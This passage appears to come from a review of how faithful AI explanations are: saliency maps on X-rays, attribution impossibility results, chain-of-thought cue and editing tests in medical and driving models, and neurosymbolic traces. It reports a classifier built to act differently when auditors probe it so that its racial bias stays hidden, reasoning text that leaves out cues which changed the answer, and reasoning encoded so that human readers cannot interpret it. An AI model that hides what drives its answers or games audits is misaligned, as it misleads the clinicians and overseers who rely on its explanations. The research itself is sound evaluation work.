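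Failing a sanity check is less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

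*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applies the random-weights test to eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays. Five methods failed the test on one set and two failed it on the other. The study also measured how well the maps located abnormalities and how consistent they were from one trained network to another. Every method failed at least one criterion, and all did worse than networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities. A hospital that wants to locate lesions should use a network trained for that purpose instead of a heat map from a classifier.

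### Agreement with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison of attribution methods with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays, and their outlines served as the correct answers. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how well radiologists agree with one another. The researchers tested seven attribution methods on networks that had learned to detect the findings without seeing any outlines.

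Grad-CAM generally did best, but it was still worse than the second group of radiologists. The overlap between its highlighted areas and the correct outlines was about a quarter lower on average. On an easier test, where the brightest point only had to lie inside the outline, its success rate was 29 per cent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 66 per cent. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, both involving areas of lung that contain too little air.

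The most puzzling result was for tubes, pacemakers and other devices, which the networks detected almost perfectly, with a score of 0.969 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. The maps may have misrepresented the networks, or the networks may have recognised these patients by something else in the picture, in which case the maps might have been accurate. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. A perfectly faithful map of a classifier that relied on a marker in the corner would score zero in this study, so the study measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The poor scores still matter to a clinician who uses the map to decide where to look.

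Results for three-dimensional scans are worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps for a conventional network, 50 from each of three datasets. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core. The study proposes a different kind of network, whose attention weights marked the slices better. Its maps are therefore more useful to a radiologist but not necessarily more faithful, as the ERASER results showed for attention weights.

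### Deceptive models and an impossibility theorem

A developer can also build a model whose attributions hide what it relies on. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods query a model with altered inputs that often look unlike real data, so the researchers built a classifier that tried to detect those inputs. For real people, it predicted reoffending from race alone. When it detected an altered input, it used a harmless feature unrelated to race. Because LIME and SHAP queried it mostly with altered inputs, in many cases they reported the harmless feature as the most important one. An auditor who relied on these attributions could have approved a classifier that discriminated by race. Changing only the race in real records and running them again would have given the auditor a better chance of catching it.

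Attributions can fail without any deception. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data. Second, if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters often present as strengths.

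In a model with one feature, that feature's score must equal the difference between the model's output and its average output. If the output is 0.9 and the average is 0.5, the score is 0.4, whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The score depends on what the model does at the baseline, far from the current input, but the user wants to know how small changes to that input would affect the output.

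The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any behaviour near an input and any score, there is a model that has both, provided that the features are continuous and the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. It follows that no rule based on the score can be guaranteed to beat guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule has at least a 90 per cent chance of flagging any classifier that responds to the marker, it can't guarantee more than a 10 per cent chance of clearing one that ignores the marker. Flagging 90 per cent of classifiers at random, without using the scores, would do just as well.

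This result concerns the worst case, and training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular and three made up of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests may be too pessimistic for medicine, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature. A radiologist wants to know whether a whole marker or shadow mattered, and it can have a large effect on the output even if each of its pixels has little.

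They propose changing the feature and running the model again. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that for ten pixels containing a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of the models whose output is sensitive to it, with no false alarms. This would take under four minutes at a hundred runs per second, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and the user has to know which pixels to suspect.

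*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If a printed date always accompanies the marker, one training run may produce a network that relies on the marker, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on the date. A faithful ranking has to put the marker first for one network and the date first for the other, so it can't be stable. The ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. This matters most to a scientist who wants to learn about the disease from the ranking. An authority that certifies one frozen network can give up stability, because it only needs to know what that network does, but it can't reuse the explanation for the next version.

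### Finding faults and approving decisions

The best argument for attributions is that they have exposed serious faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease from chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks of this kind and found that they did much worse on images from other hospitals. The training images of infected and uninfected patients had come from different sources, so a network could infer the diagnosis from anything that revealed the source. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images as well as the lungs. The researchers also used a second kind of network to alter X-rays so that the classifier's output changed, and looked at which parts of the image it altered.

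A heat map can be wrong quite often and still be useful in this way. If it highlights the marker, an engineer can cover the marker, run the network again and see whether the output changes. Ruling out a false lead takes only a few minutes. But an authority deciding whether to approve the network wants to know that no such fault exists, and a map that highlights only the lungs is weak evidence of that. The map may have missed the marker, and the next X-ray may contain a different distraction. A later study by Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions may fail to reveal a false clue if the user doesn't already suspect it.

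*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends a more ambitious use of these explanations, by clinicians at work. It accepts that the explanations only approximate what the network does, but argues that approximations are often valuable, as simplified models are in science, and that human experts also give reasons that don't match the processes in their brains. It cites one study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change, and another in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate.

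A summary can leave out detail without being false, as when we describe a network by saying that it outputs the larger of two numbers. Hatherley and colleagues are therefore right to reject the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument. She has argued that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues are also right that a hospital can have good reasons to use an explanation that only helps its doctors to catch errors.

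Their claim that explanations give clinicians some causal understanding of the network is weaker. It holds if people can predict how the network will respond to changed inputs, which depends on the model and the method. All the common attribution methods are reliable for a linear model, but for image networks, experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues found them little better than guessing. The comparison with human experts also gives the claim little support, since examiners and colleagues have other ways to learn how a doctor thinks.

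Hatherley and colleagues give the most telling objection to their own view in a footnote. A manager rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, when the real reason is that it would threaten the manager's own job. Lack of money may justify the rejection, but the manager would still refuse if the money were available. Similarly, a heat map centred on a real tumour can justify a biopsy even if the network was responding to the marker and will report a tumour in the next healthy patient whose X-ray has that marker.

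## Explanations that a model gives in words

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which are easier to read than scores on pixels. For example, a model might write that a patient's potassium is 6.2 and that one of her drugs raises potassium, so her doctor should stop that drug. This kind of text, called stated reasoning, can fail in the same way as the manager's excuse, because the model might have given the same advice if her potassium had been normal.

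### How the text comes about

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time the network runs, it takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model produces both its reasons and its answer this way. Yang (2026) points out in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that people can read only what goes into each run and what comes out. The calculations in between are as opaque as those of an image classifier.

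The usual stages of training don't check a model's explanation against the calculations that produced its answer. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a vast collection of documents, so it learns what people tend to write when they give reasons. A case report, for example, describes how a doctor reached a diagnosis, not how a network did. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewarded verifiably correct solutions, not the wording of the intermediate steps. This kind of training favours text that helps the model reach right answers, but it doesn't penalise the model for giving a reason that had no effect on the answer or omitting one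 that did.

A model's written reasons can influence its answer only if they come before it. If the model writes "B" and then justifies it, the justification didn't exist when the model wrote "B". If the reasons come first, they are part of the input the network uses to produce the answer, but they don't necessarily influence it. The network may already favour B based on the question alone and then write reasons that lead to it.

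### Adding a cue

A simple test can show that stated reasoning has left something out:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
3. If the answer switches to B, check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

If the remark changed the answer, reasoning that discusses only the medicine is incomplete. Reasoning that mentions the professor may still omit other influences that nobody tested. A few answers may also switch by chance, because any added text can change a close decision.

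Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to the prompts of language models. In one case, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, and their explanations didn't mention the cause. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the cue out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made models rely on cues more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

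Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the cue. The share that did ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. Young also scored the cases with a looser method that counted any reasoning containing a telltale keyword and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

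| What the cue claims about an option | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

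The results of the two methods differ most for the professor cue. A model that writes "the professor favours B, but I will work it out myself" and then answers B has mentioned the cue but not reported relying on it. The result also depends on how the cue is worded. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A hospital therefore couldn't treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

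Which text people see also matters. A reasoning model first writes a long working text, which many products hide or shorten, and then a reply. In a keyword search, Young found the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4 per cent of its 10,506 cases, the working text mentioned the cue and the reply left it out, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. A clinician who sees only the reply is therefore less likely to learn about the cue.

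All these cues are fairly obvious. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that models trained to reason mention easy and moderately difficult cues more often than other models do, but struggle with subtle ones. Real faults are more likely to be subtle. Nobody put the marker in the corner of the X-rays as a test, and an auditor who doesn't suspect that the model uses it won't look for it in the model's explanation.

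### Editing the reasoning

Another test changes the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes too. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the text, it didn't depend on that half. If a mistake in one step carries through to the answer, the model used that step. The reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

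Reasoning can pass this test and still fail the cue test. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to write an argument for B, and the model then picks B because of that argument. Editing the argument would change the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn that the professor's remark prompted the argument. To trust stated reasoning as a full explanation, we would need evidence that the answer depends on the text and that the text omits nothing important.

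### Clinical questions

Medical versions of the cue test give similar results. In *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), seven models answered 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, including false appeals to clinical guidelines. The rate of acknowledgement averaged less than 10 per cent for two kinds of cue, one of which was a reference to the model's own earlier answer. The best model, QwQ-32B, reached 84 per cent on some cues, while GPT-4o stayed between 20 and 30 per cent.

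Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the prompt included a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74, 80 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A model trained to follow instructions might reasonably accept a hint stated as fact, but its explanation should still mention the hint. A referral letter that names the wrong disease could have the same effect, and the doctor would then see what looks like an independent opinion when the model had only agreed with the letter.

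Other studies delete the facts that an explanation cites. Afolabi and colleagues required each step of the reasoning to quote the question, then blanked out the quotations one at a time. Only about 10 per cent of the deletions changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions, and removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3 per cent of the time. For one question about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini cited the baby's unusual facial features and a heart defect, among other things. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not.

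These percentages may make the explanations look worse than they are, because a fact can matter without being necessary, as in the OR model. If a researcher deletes one of a patient's four signs of heart failure, the other three may be enough for the model to give the same answer. Afolabi and colleagues accept that single deletions give only a lower bound on how much the cited facts matter.

Deleting the facts an explanation cites also can't reveal what it leaves out. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) addresses both problems by measuring how much each concept in a question affects the answer and comparing this with how often the explanations mention it. On medical exam questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (uncertainty range 0.18 to 0.77) and the other models scored lower. On one question, the patient's mental state on arrival was among the strongest influences on a model's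 answer, but its explanations rarely mentioned it. The models in all these clinical studies date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better or worse.

### Medical images

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) applied the editing test to LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two models that answer questions about medical images. The images included head scans, chest X-rays and abdominal scans. Another language model changed exactly one clinical detail in the reasoning, for instance from "enlarged" to "normal", and worked out which answer the edited text implied. A model passes this test only if its answer changes to the implied one.

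When the researchers inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in 73.5 per cent of cases and MedGemma in 61.6 per cent. Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3 per cent of answers, so the models were responding to the content. But when the researchers presented the same edit as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in only 33.3 per cent of cases. How much a model's answers appear to depend on its reasoning therefore varies with how the tester presents the edit. Inserting the text as the model's own is the better test because it is closest to normal use.

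LLaVA-Med was worst at following changes between left and right, and gave the answer implied by the edit in only 17.2 per cent of 29 cases. MedGemma did so in 47.4 per cent of 38 cases, which was below its overall score but above its scores for changes in density or location. Both samples are small. A report that describes a shadow in the left lung may therefore accompany an answer that doesn't depend on the word "left". Confusing the sides can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

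The high overall scores are less reassuring than they seem. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under 11 words, such as a sentence saying that the heart's outline appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence is practically the answer, so editing it will naturally change the answer. The sentence doesn't explain how the model got from the pixels to the word "enlarged", which was the difficult part of the task. The model might have written it because of the heart's outline, the marker in the corner, or the fact that people tend to ask this question about patients with enlarged hearts.

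Testers can rule out one of these possibilities by changing the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist replace medical images with blank ones or with other patients' images, and look for cases where the model gives the same answer and still describes what it supposedly saw. If a model gives the same answer when the image is blank, a shadow it claims to see can't be the reason for that answer.

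### A reason and a path

Some driving models also output explanations in words. They take in camera images and the car's recent motion, and output a sentence of explanation and a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 generates the reason first, then predicts 64 positions at intervals of a tenth of a second. A separate decoder turns its output into a smooth path that a car can physically drive. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

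*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) trained several such models on about 50,000 scenes from real driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons in the training data, working from the path that a human driver had taken. The models thus learned to imitate justifications written afterwards for someone else's driving.

Song and colleagues then retrained the model with different parts of the data left out. Removing the reasoning hardly affected the quality of the planned paths, but removing the car's speed, recent positions and route made them much worse. A model trained without images or reasoning scored at least as well as one trained on all the data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good planning did not restore a substantial link between the reasons and the paths.

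The experiment shows that a model can score well on this test without the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that a model trained with reasoning doesn't use it, because retraining produces a different network. Song and colleagues also found that their models paid most attention to the speed and position data while planning, but attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a network uses. The blind model's success suggests that the planning test was too easy, since nobody could drive safely through real traffic without seeing it.

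### Training for agreement

To strengthen the link between Alpamayo-R1's reasoning and its driving, NVIDIA's developers added reinforcement learning after ordinary training. They rewarded the model for good reasoning (as judged by another model), good trajectories, and agreement between the two. They report that agreement rose by 37 per cent and the quality of the reasoning by 45 per cent.

Checking whether a driving model's explanation agrees with the car's path can reveal clear faults, such as announcing a left turn and going right, but agreement is a much weaker property than faithfulness. If the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and the car slows down, the path matches "slow down" but can't confirm "for the pedestrian". The car may have slowed because the vehicle in front did, in which case it might hit the next pedestrian who crosses an empty road. The network may even have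 determined the path before it wrote "slow down". Rewarding agreement can teach a model either to follow what it writes or to write whatever matches the path it was already going to take, since both earn the same reward.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) summarises two tests of whether a driving model's stated reasoning affects its actions. In one, researchers disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data, and the planned path moved 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it didn't. But a disturbance could have changed the reason and the path separately, for example by hiding a truck, so this result doesn't show that the reason affected the path. The other study edited the reasoning directly in a driving simulator. It concluded that the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, affects its actions, while that of another model, ORION, has no effect.

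*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 planned slightly better when their reasoning was hidden from the part of the model that plans the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a scene in which Alpamayo 1.5 gave a stopped truck on the left as its reason to move right. After the researchers altered the image, the model's explanation changed to moving left because of a vehicle coming from the right, but its planned path stayed roughly the same.

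These results can all be true, because the reasoning may change where the car goes in some scenes without making it drive better on average, and may change nothing in others. For a safety case, an engineer therefore can't assume that a given sentence influenced the path beside it. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes a more modest use, in which software compares the words with the path while the car is driving. This check can give a useful warning when the two don't match, though a match proves little.

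### When the task is too hard to do without writing

Stated reasoning plausibly becomes more informative as tasks get harder, because a single run of a network passes through a fixed number of layers and can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. To work out an infusion rate from a patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, a model may have to write down intermediate results and read them back in later runs. The answer would then depend on those numbers, and a pharmacist who checked them could find a mistake. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can help people monitor a model even if it is an imperfect record.

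Bolla and colleagues' results seem to support this. Removing a concept that MiniMax-M2.5 had cited changed its answer 3.5 per cent of the time on easy questions and 38.2 per cent of the time on hard ones. The other five models showed the same trend. But there were only 23 hard questions, and the researchers deleted concepts from the questions, not from the models' reasoning, so the study doesn't show that the models needed to write out their reasoning.

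Random variation in the models' answers may also explain the trend. A model with low confidence in its answer will change it more often whatever the researchers delete. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six, gave the same answer in 73 per cent of repeated runs of an unchanged question and kept its answer after 72 per cent of the deletions. The repeated runs used random sampling, and if the deletion runs did too, chance alone could account for that model's score. Across all six models, the concepts seemed to matter most when the answers varied most from run to run, as we would expect if much of the effect were noise.

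The evidence from driving is no clearer. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult scenes than a version that outputs only a trajectory, so learning to reason may have helped there. But the later models planned slightly better with the reasoning hidden. Training on reasons may improve the network's internal processing so that it can then plan without the text.

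Even if the argument is right, it covers only part of what these systems do. Braking for a red light or spotting a tumour is mostly perception, which neural networks could do long before they could write sentences. A task that is hard in general may also be easy in a particular case. If a referral letter names a disease, a model can answer a difficult diagnostic question by copying the name, and still write a long argument that it didn't need to reach the answer. The cue tests create this situation.

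Even when a model's answer depends on the text it writes, that text may not mean what it appears to mean. Roger and Greenblatt, cited by Young, showed that language models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text that human readers can't interpret. A pharmacist can guard against this by redoing the calculation from the written numbers alone. A computer can do the same if the model writes its steps as a program, because the answer then comes from running the program rather than from the model's next token.

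## Programmatic reasoning over explicit symbols

Anyone who reads the steps of a program is reading the computation itself, and designers of neurosymbolic systems try to get this benefit for tasks that start with an image or a patient's notes. A neural network first turns the raw input into symbols, which are named items such as "pedestrian ahead" or "potassium above 6", usually with a probability for each. An ordinary program then works out the output from the symbols. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, call these two stages perception and reasoning, and describe the program as a faithful explanation of the output. The argument for that claim is short:

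1. The network gives the program the values of the named symbols and nothing else.
2. The program computes the output from those values alone.
3. The trace, which lists the values and steps of one run, comes from the same run that produced the output.
4. The trace therefore correctly describes how the output followed from the symbols.

If the premises hold, nobody needs to test whether the trace is faithful, because the program that people read is the program that ran. But as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out, such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation and don't explain how the network arrived at its symbols. For example, a trace can guarantee that a car braked because its network gave a red light a probability of 0.7, but not that it braked because the light was red.

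### Stopping at a junction

Suppose a car's program has one rule, which is to stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is ahead. From a camera image, the network gives the red light a probability of 0.7 and the pedestrian a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the program can multiply to find the probability of each combination:

| Light is red | Pedestrian is ahead | Probability | Rule |
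|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Stop |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Drive on |

The three "stop" rows add up to 0.76, and subtracting the last row from 1 gives the same result. If the developers have set the car to brake whenever this probability is above 0.5, the trace is:

1. Light is red: 0.7 (from the network).
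2. Pedestrian is ahead: 0.2 (from the network).
3. Neither is true: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
4. The rule requires a stop: 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.
5. 0.76 is above 0.5, so brake.

(Real developers would probably choose a much lower threshold, to be on the safe side.)

Independence is doubtful here because pedestrians tend to cross when cars have a red light. The probability of having to stop would be 0.7 if pedestrians crossed only on red and 0.9 if they crossed only on green. Marra and colleagues point out that neurosymbolic systems don't have to assume independence, and that some model dependencies between symbols. The assumption is at least visible in the third line of the trace, so an engineer can object to it.

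Someone who knows that the light is green can set the first symbol to 0 and run the program again. The probability of having to stop falls to 0.2, and the car drives on. Setting the pedestrian symbol to 0 instead lowers the probability only to 0.7, so the car still brakes. The decision to brake therefore depended on the red-light symbol. Setting a symbol to 0 gives the program a normal input, unlike covering part of an image.

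Engineers can find faults in the same way. Suppose the car drives on at a green light although someone has just stepped off the kerb. An engineer replaces the network's values for that scene with the true ones (0 for the red light and 1 for the pedestrian) and reruns the program. If it outputs "stop", the fault was in perception, and the network may need more training images of people stepping off kerbs. If it still outputs "drive on", the rule is wrong, perhaps because a programmer typed "and" instead of "or". If the person was a cyclist and the program has no symbol for cyclists, the developers need to add one.

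The trace also shows errors that did no harm. If the network misses a pedestrian while the light is red, the car stops anyway, so an engineer who looked only at the car's behaviour would never notice the error.

The rule itself suits the usual certification methods. Engineers can trace it to a written requirement and test all four combinations of the symbols, but they still can't do this for the network.

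### Logic programs over a network's outputs

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a language for probabilistic logic so that neural networks can supply some of the probabilities. The programmer writes the rules and states which network provides which symbol. To answer a question, such as whether the car should stop, the software takes four steps:

1. It gathers the rules and facts that bear on the question and runs the networks that they mention.
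2. It combines them into one logical formula, such as "red light or pedestrian".
3. It converts the formula into a diagram in a form that is efficient to evaluate.
4. It works up the diagram from the bottom, multiplying probabilities at each "and" and adding them at each "or".

The networks can learn from correct final answers, without labels for the symbols. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, a player wins if a ball drawn from an urn is red or at least one of two coins shows heads. The network receives images of the coins, but its only training labels are wins and losses. At one point it estimates the probability of heads as 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the program sets the probability of a red ball at 0.5. The probability of winning is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96, by the same reasoning as for the car. The software also calculates how strongly this probability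 responds to each of the network's estimates, which is 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second. Backpropagation uses these figures to adjust the network's weights.

For the car, the corresponding figures are 0.8 for the red light and 0.3 for the pedestrian. If the human driver stopped in this scene in the training data, training raises both probabilities, with a stronger push on the red light, even if the driver stopped for a pedestrian. Training on final answers can therefore lead to a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives right answers although its symbols don't represent the concepts they are named after.

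This kind of training often works well, though. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, giving it only their sum, and it learned to read the digits. Because the program already contained the rules of addition, the system could then add three-digit numbers without more training. The network and the program each use the other "as a black box", in the paper's words, so the system's trace explains how the sum follows from the digits but not why the network read a certain squiggle as a 3.

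A trace can also become too long to read. Twenty yes-or-no symbols have more than a million combinations, and Marra and colleagues note that exact calculation can require too much computation. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) speeds up DeepProbLog with a logic oracle, a procedure that guides the search through these combinations. For the car, such a search could skip the pedestrian whenever the light is red, since the rule already requires a stop. Marra and colleagues describe a version that stops early and reports a range certain to contain the exact probability. These methods save computing time, but a calculation with thousands of steps is still no use to a clinician. Marra and colleagues therefore consider such systems interpretable by design only if the symbolic reasoning stays below some limit of complexity.

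### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can avoid guesswork about the symbols by training the network on labels for them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with knee X-rays for which radiologists had recorded ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. One network, g, estimates the concepts from an image x. A second model, f, computes the severity of arthritis from the concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)). The researchers compared three ways to train the two parts:

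- Independent: g learns the concepts from the images, while f learns the severity from the radiologists' concept values.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates, including its mistakes.
- Joint: both learn together, and a weight λ determines how much errors in the concepts count compared with errors in the severity.

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish on the image for a bone spur can correct that concept, and f recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's concept values with those the radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, corrections made the results slightly worse. During training, its concept values had stopped matching the concepts they were named after, so f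 was no longer suited to the true values.

These corrections show what the model would do, which is different from what would happen to the patient. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling could help a model predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

Their X-ray model also shows that a program can be unreadable even when its symbols have names. The model's second part, f, is a three-layer neural network. A user can see the ten concept values and the final severity, and can experiment with changes, but can't read how f combines the values. In a similar model for identifying birds, f is a weighted sum of 112 attributes for each species, which people can read with some patience. When the researchers tried a weighted sum for the X-rays, corrections helped less, and they didn't know why.

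Ten concepts may leave out something that matters, so a designer may want to add a direct connection from the image to the output. This makes the first premise of the argument false. The model could then judge the knee from a marker in the corner of the X-ray while still listing sensible concepts. Koh and colleagues warn that users of such a model can't cleanly correct a single concept, because the direct connection may carry the same information.

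Later work keeps the same two parts, a detector and a separate model that computes the result. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a detector that reports dots on unmarked skin. The user changes the value for dots from 1 to 0, and the second model recomputes the result. The paper's tests limit how many concepts the user may correct, which is realistic for a busy clinic. Yang recommends several layers of readable values for language models, rather than one, because an error can arise at any of many steps.

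### Control policies as programs

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to drive in a racing simulator, then used it only as a teacher in the search for a short program that drove in a similar way. They limited the search to programs whose if-then conditions choose between standard formulas for keeping a quantity near a target. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), which re-examines this work, identifies the method as a form of imitation learning. The current program drives a lap, the software records the situations it gets into, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each. The search then adjusts the program to match those actions more closely. Recording the program's own laps matters because a half-finished program may steer towards a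 wall, a situation the network never got into by itself.

The resulting program for acceleration uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration is then

3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

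where a gap is the difference between the target and the engine speed at one reading. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.16, in the middle of the track and 0 anywhere else.

Because the program is so short, Verma and colleagues could use standard software to prove, for example, that if the changes in engine speed over the last six readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration changes by no more than 0.49 from one step to the next. The tools of the time would have taken too long to check the original network.

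Here the trace explains the whole decision, and the car no longer uses a neural network. But the program's inputs were sensor readings that were already symbols. A car that relied on a camera would need a network to work out its position on the track, and the program couldn't explain that network's errors. The program explains the car's behaviour only if it does the driving. It imitates the original driving network imperfectly and laps more slowly, so it would be just another post-hoc explanation of that network.

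In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) close this gap for some very small networks. They trained networks on family relationships and on graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. Their software extracts a logical formula from a network and tries to prove that the two agree on every input of the declared kind, however many people or points it contains. One network had learned to tell whether someone has a father. The software proved that the network's output is always about −8.4 if the person has no father in the data and about 15.4 if there is one. Since a positive output means "yes", the network is equivalent to the rule "there is a y who is the father of x".

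Training produced a network that provably followed the intended rule in 74 of 100 attempts at the main tasks. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, and the inputs were already symbols. Still, with such a proof, an engineer can trust the formula on new inputs without running thousands of tests.

### Programs that a language model writes

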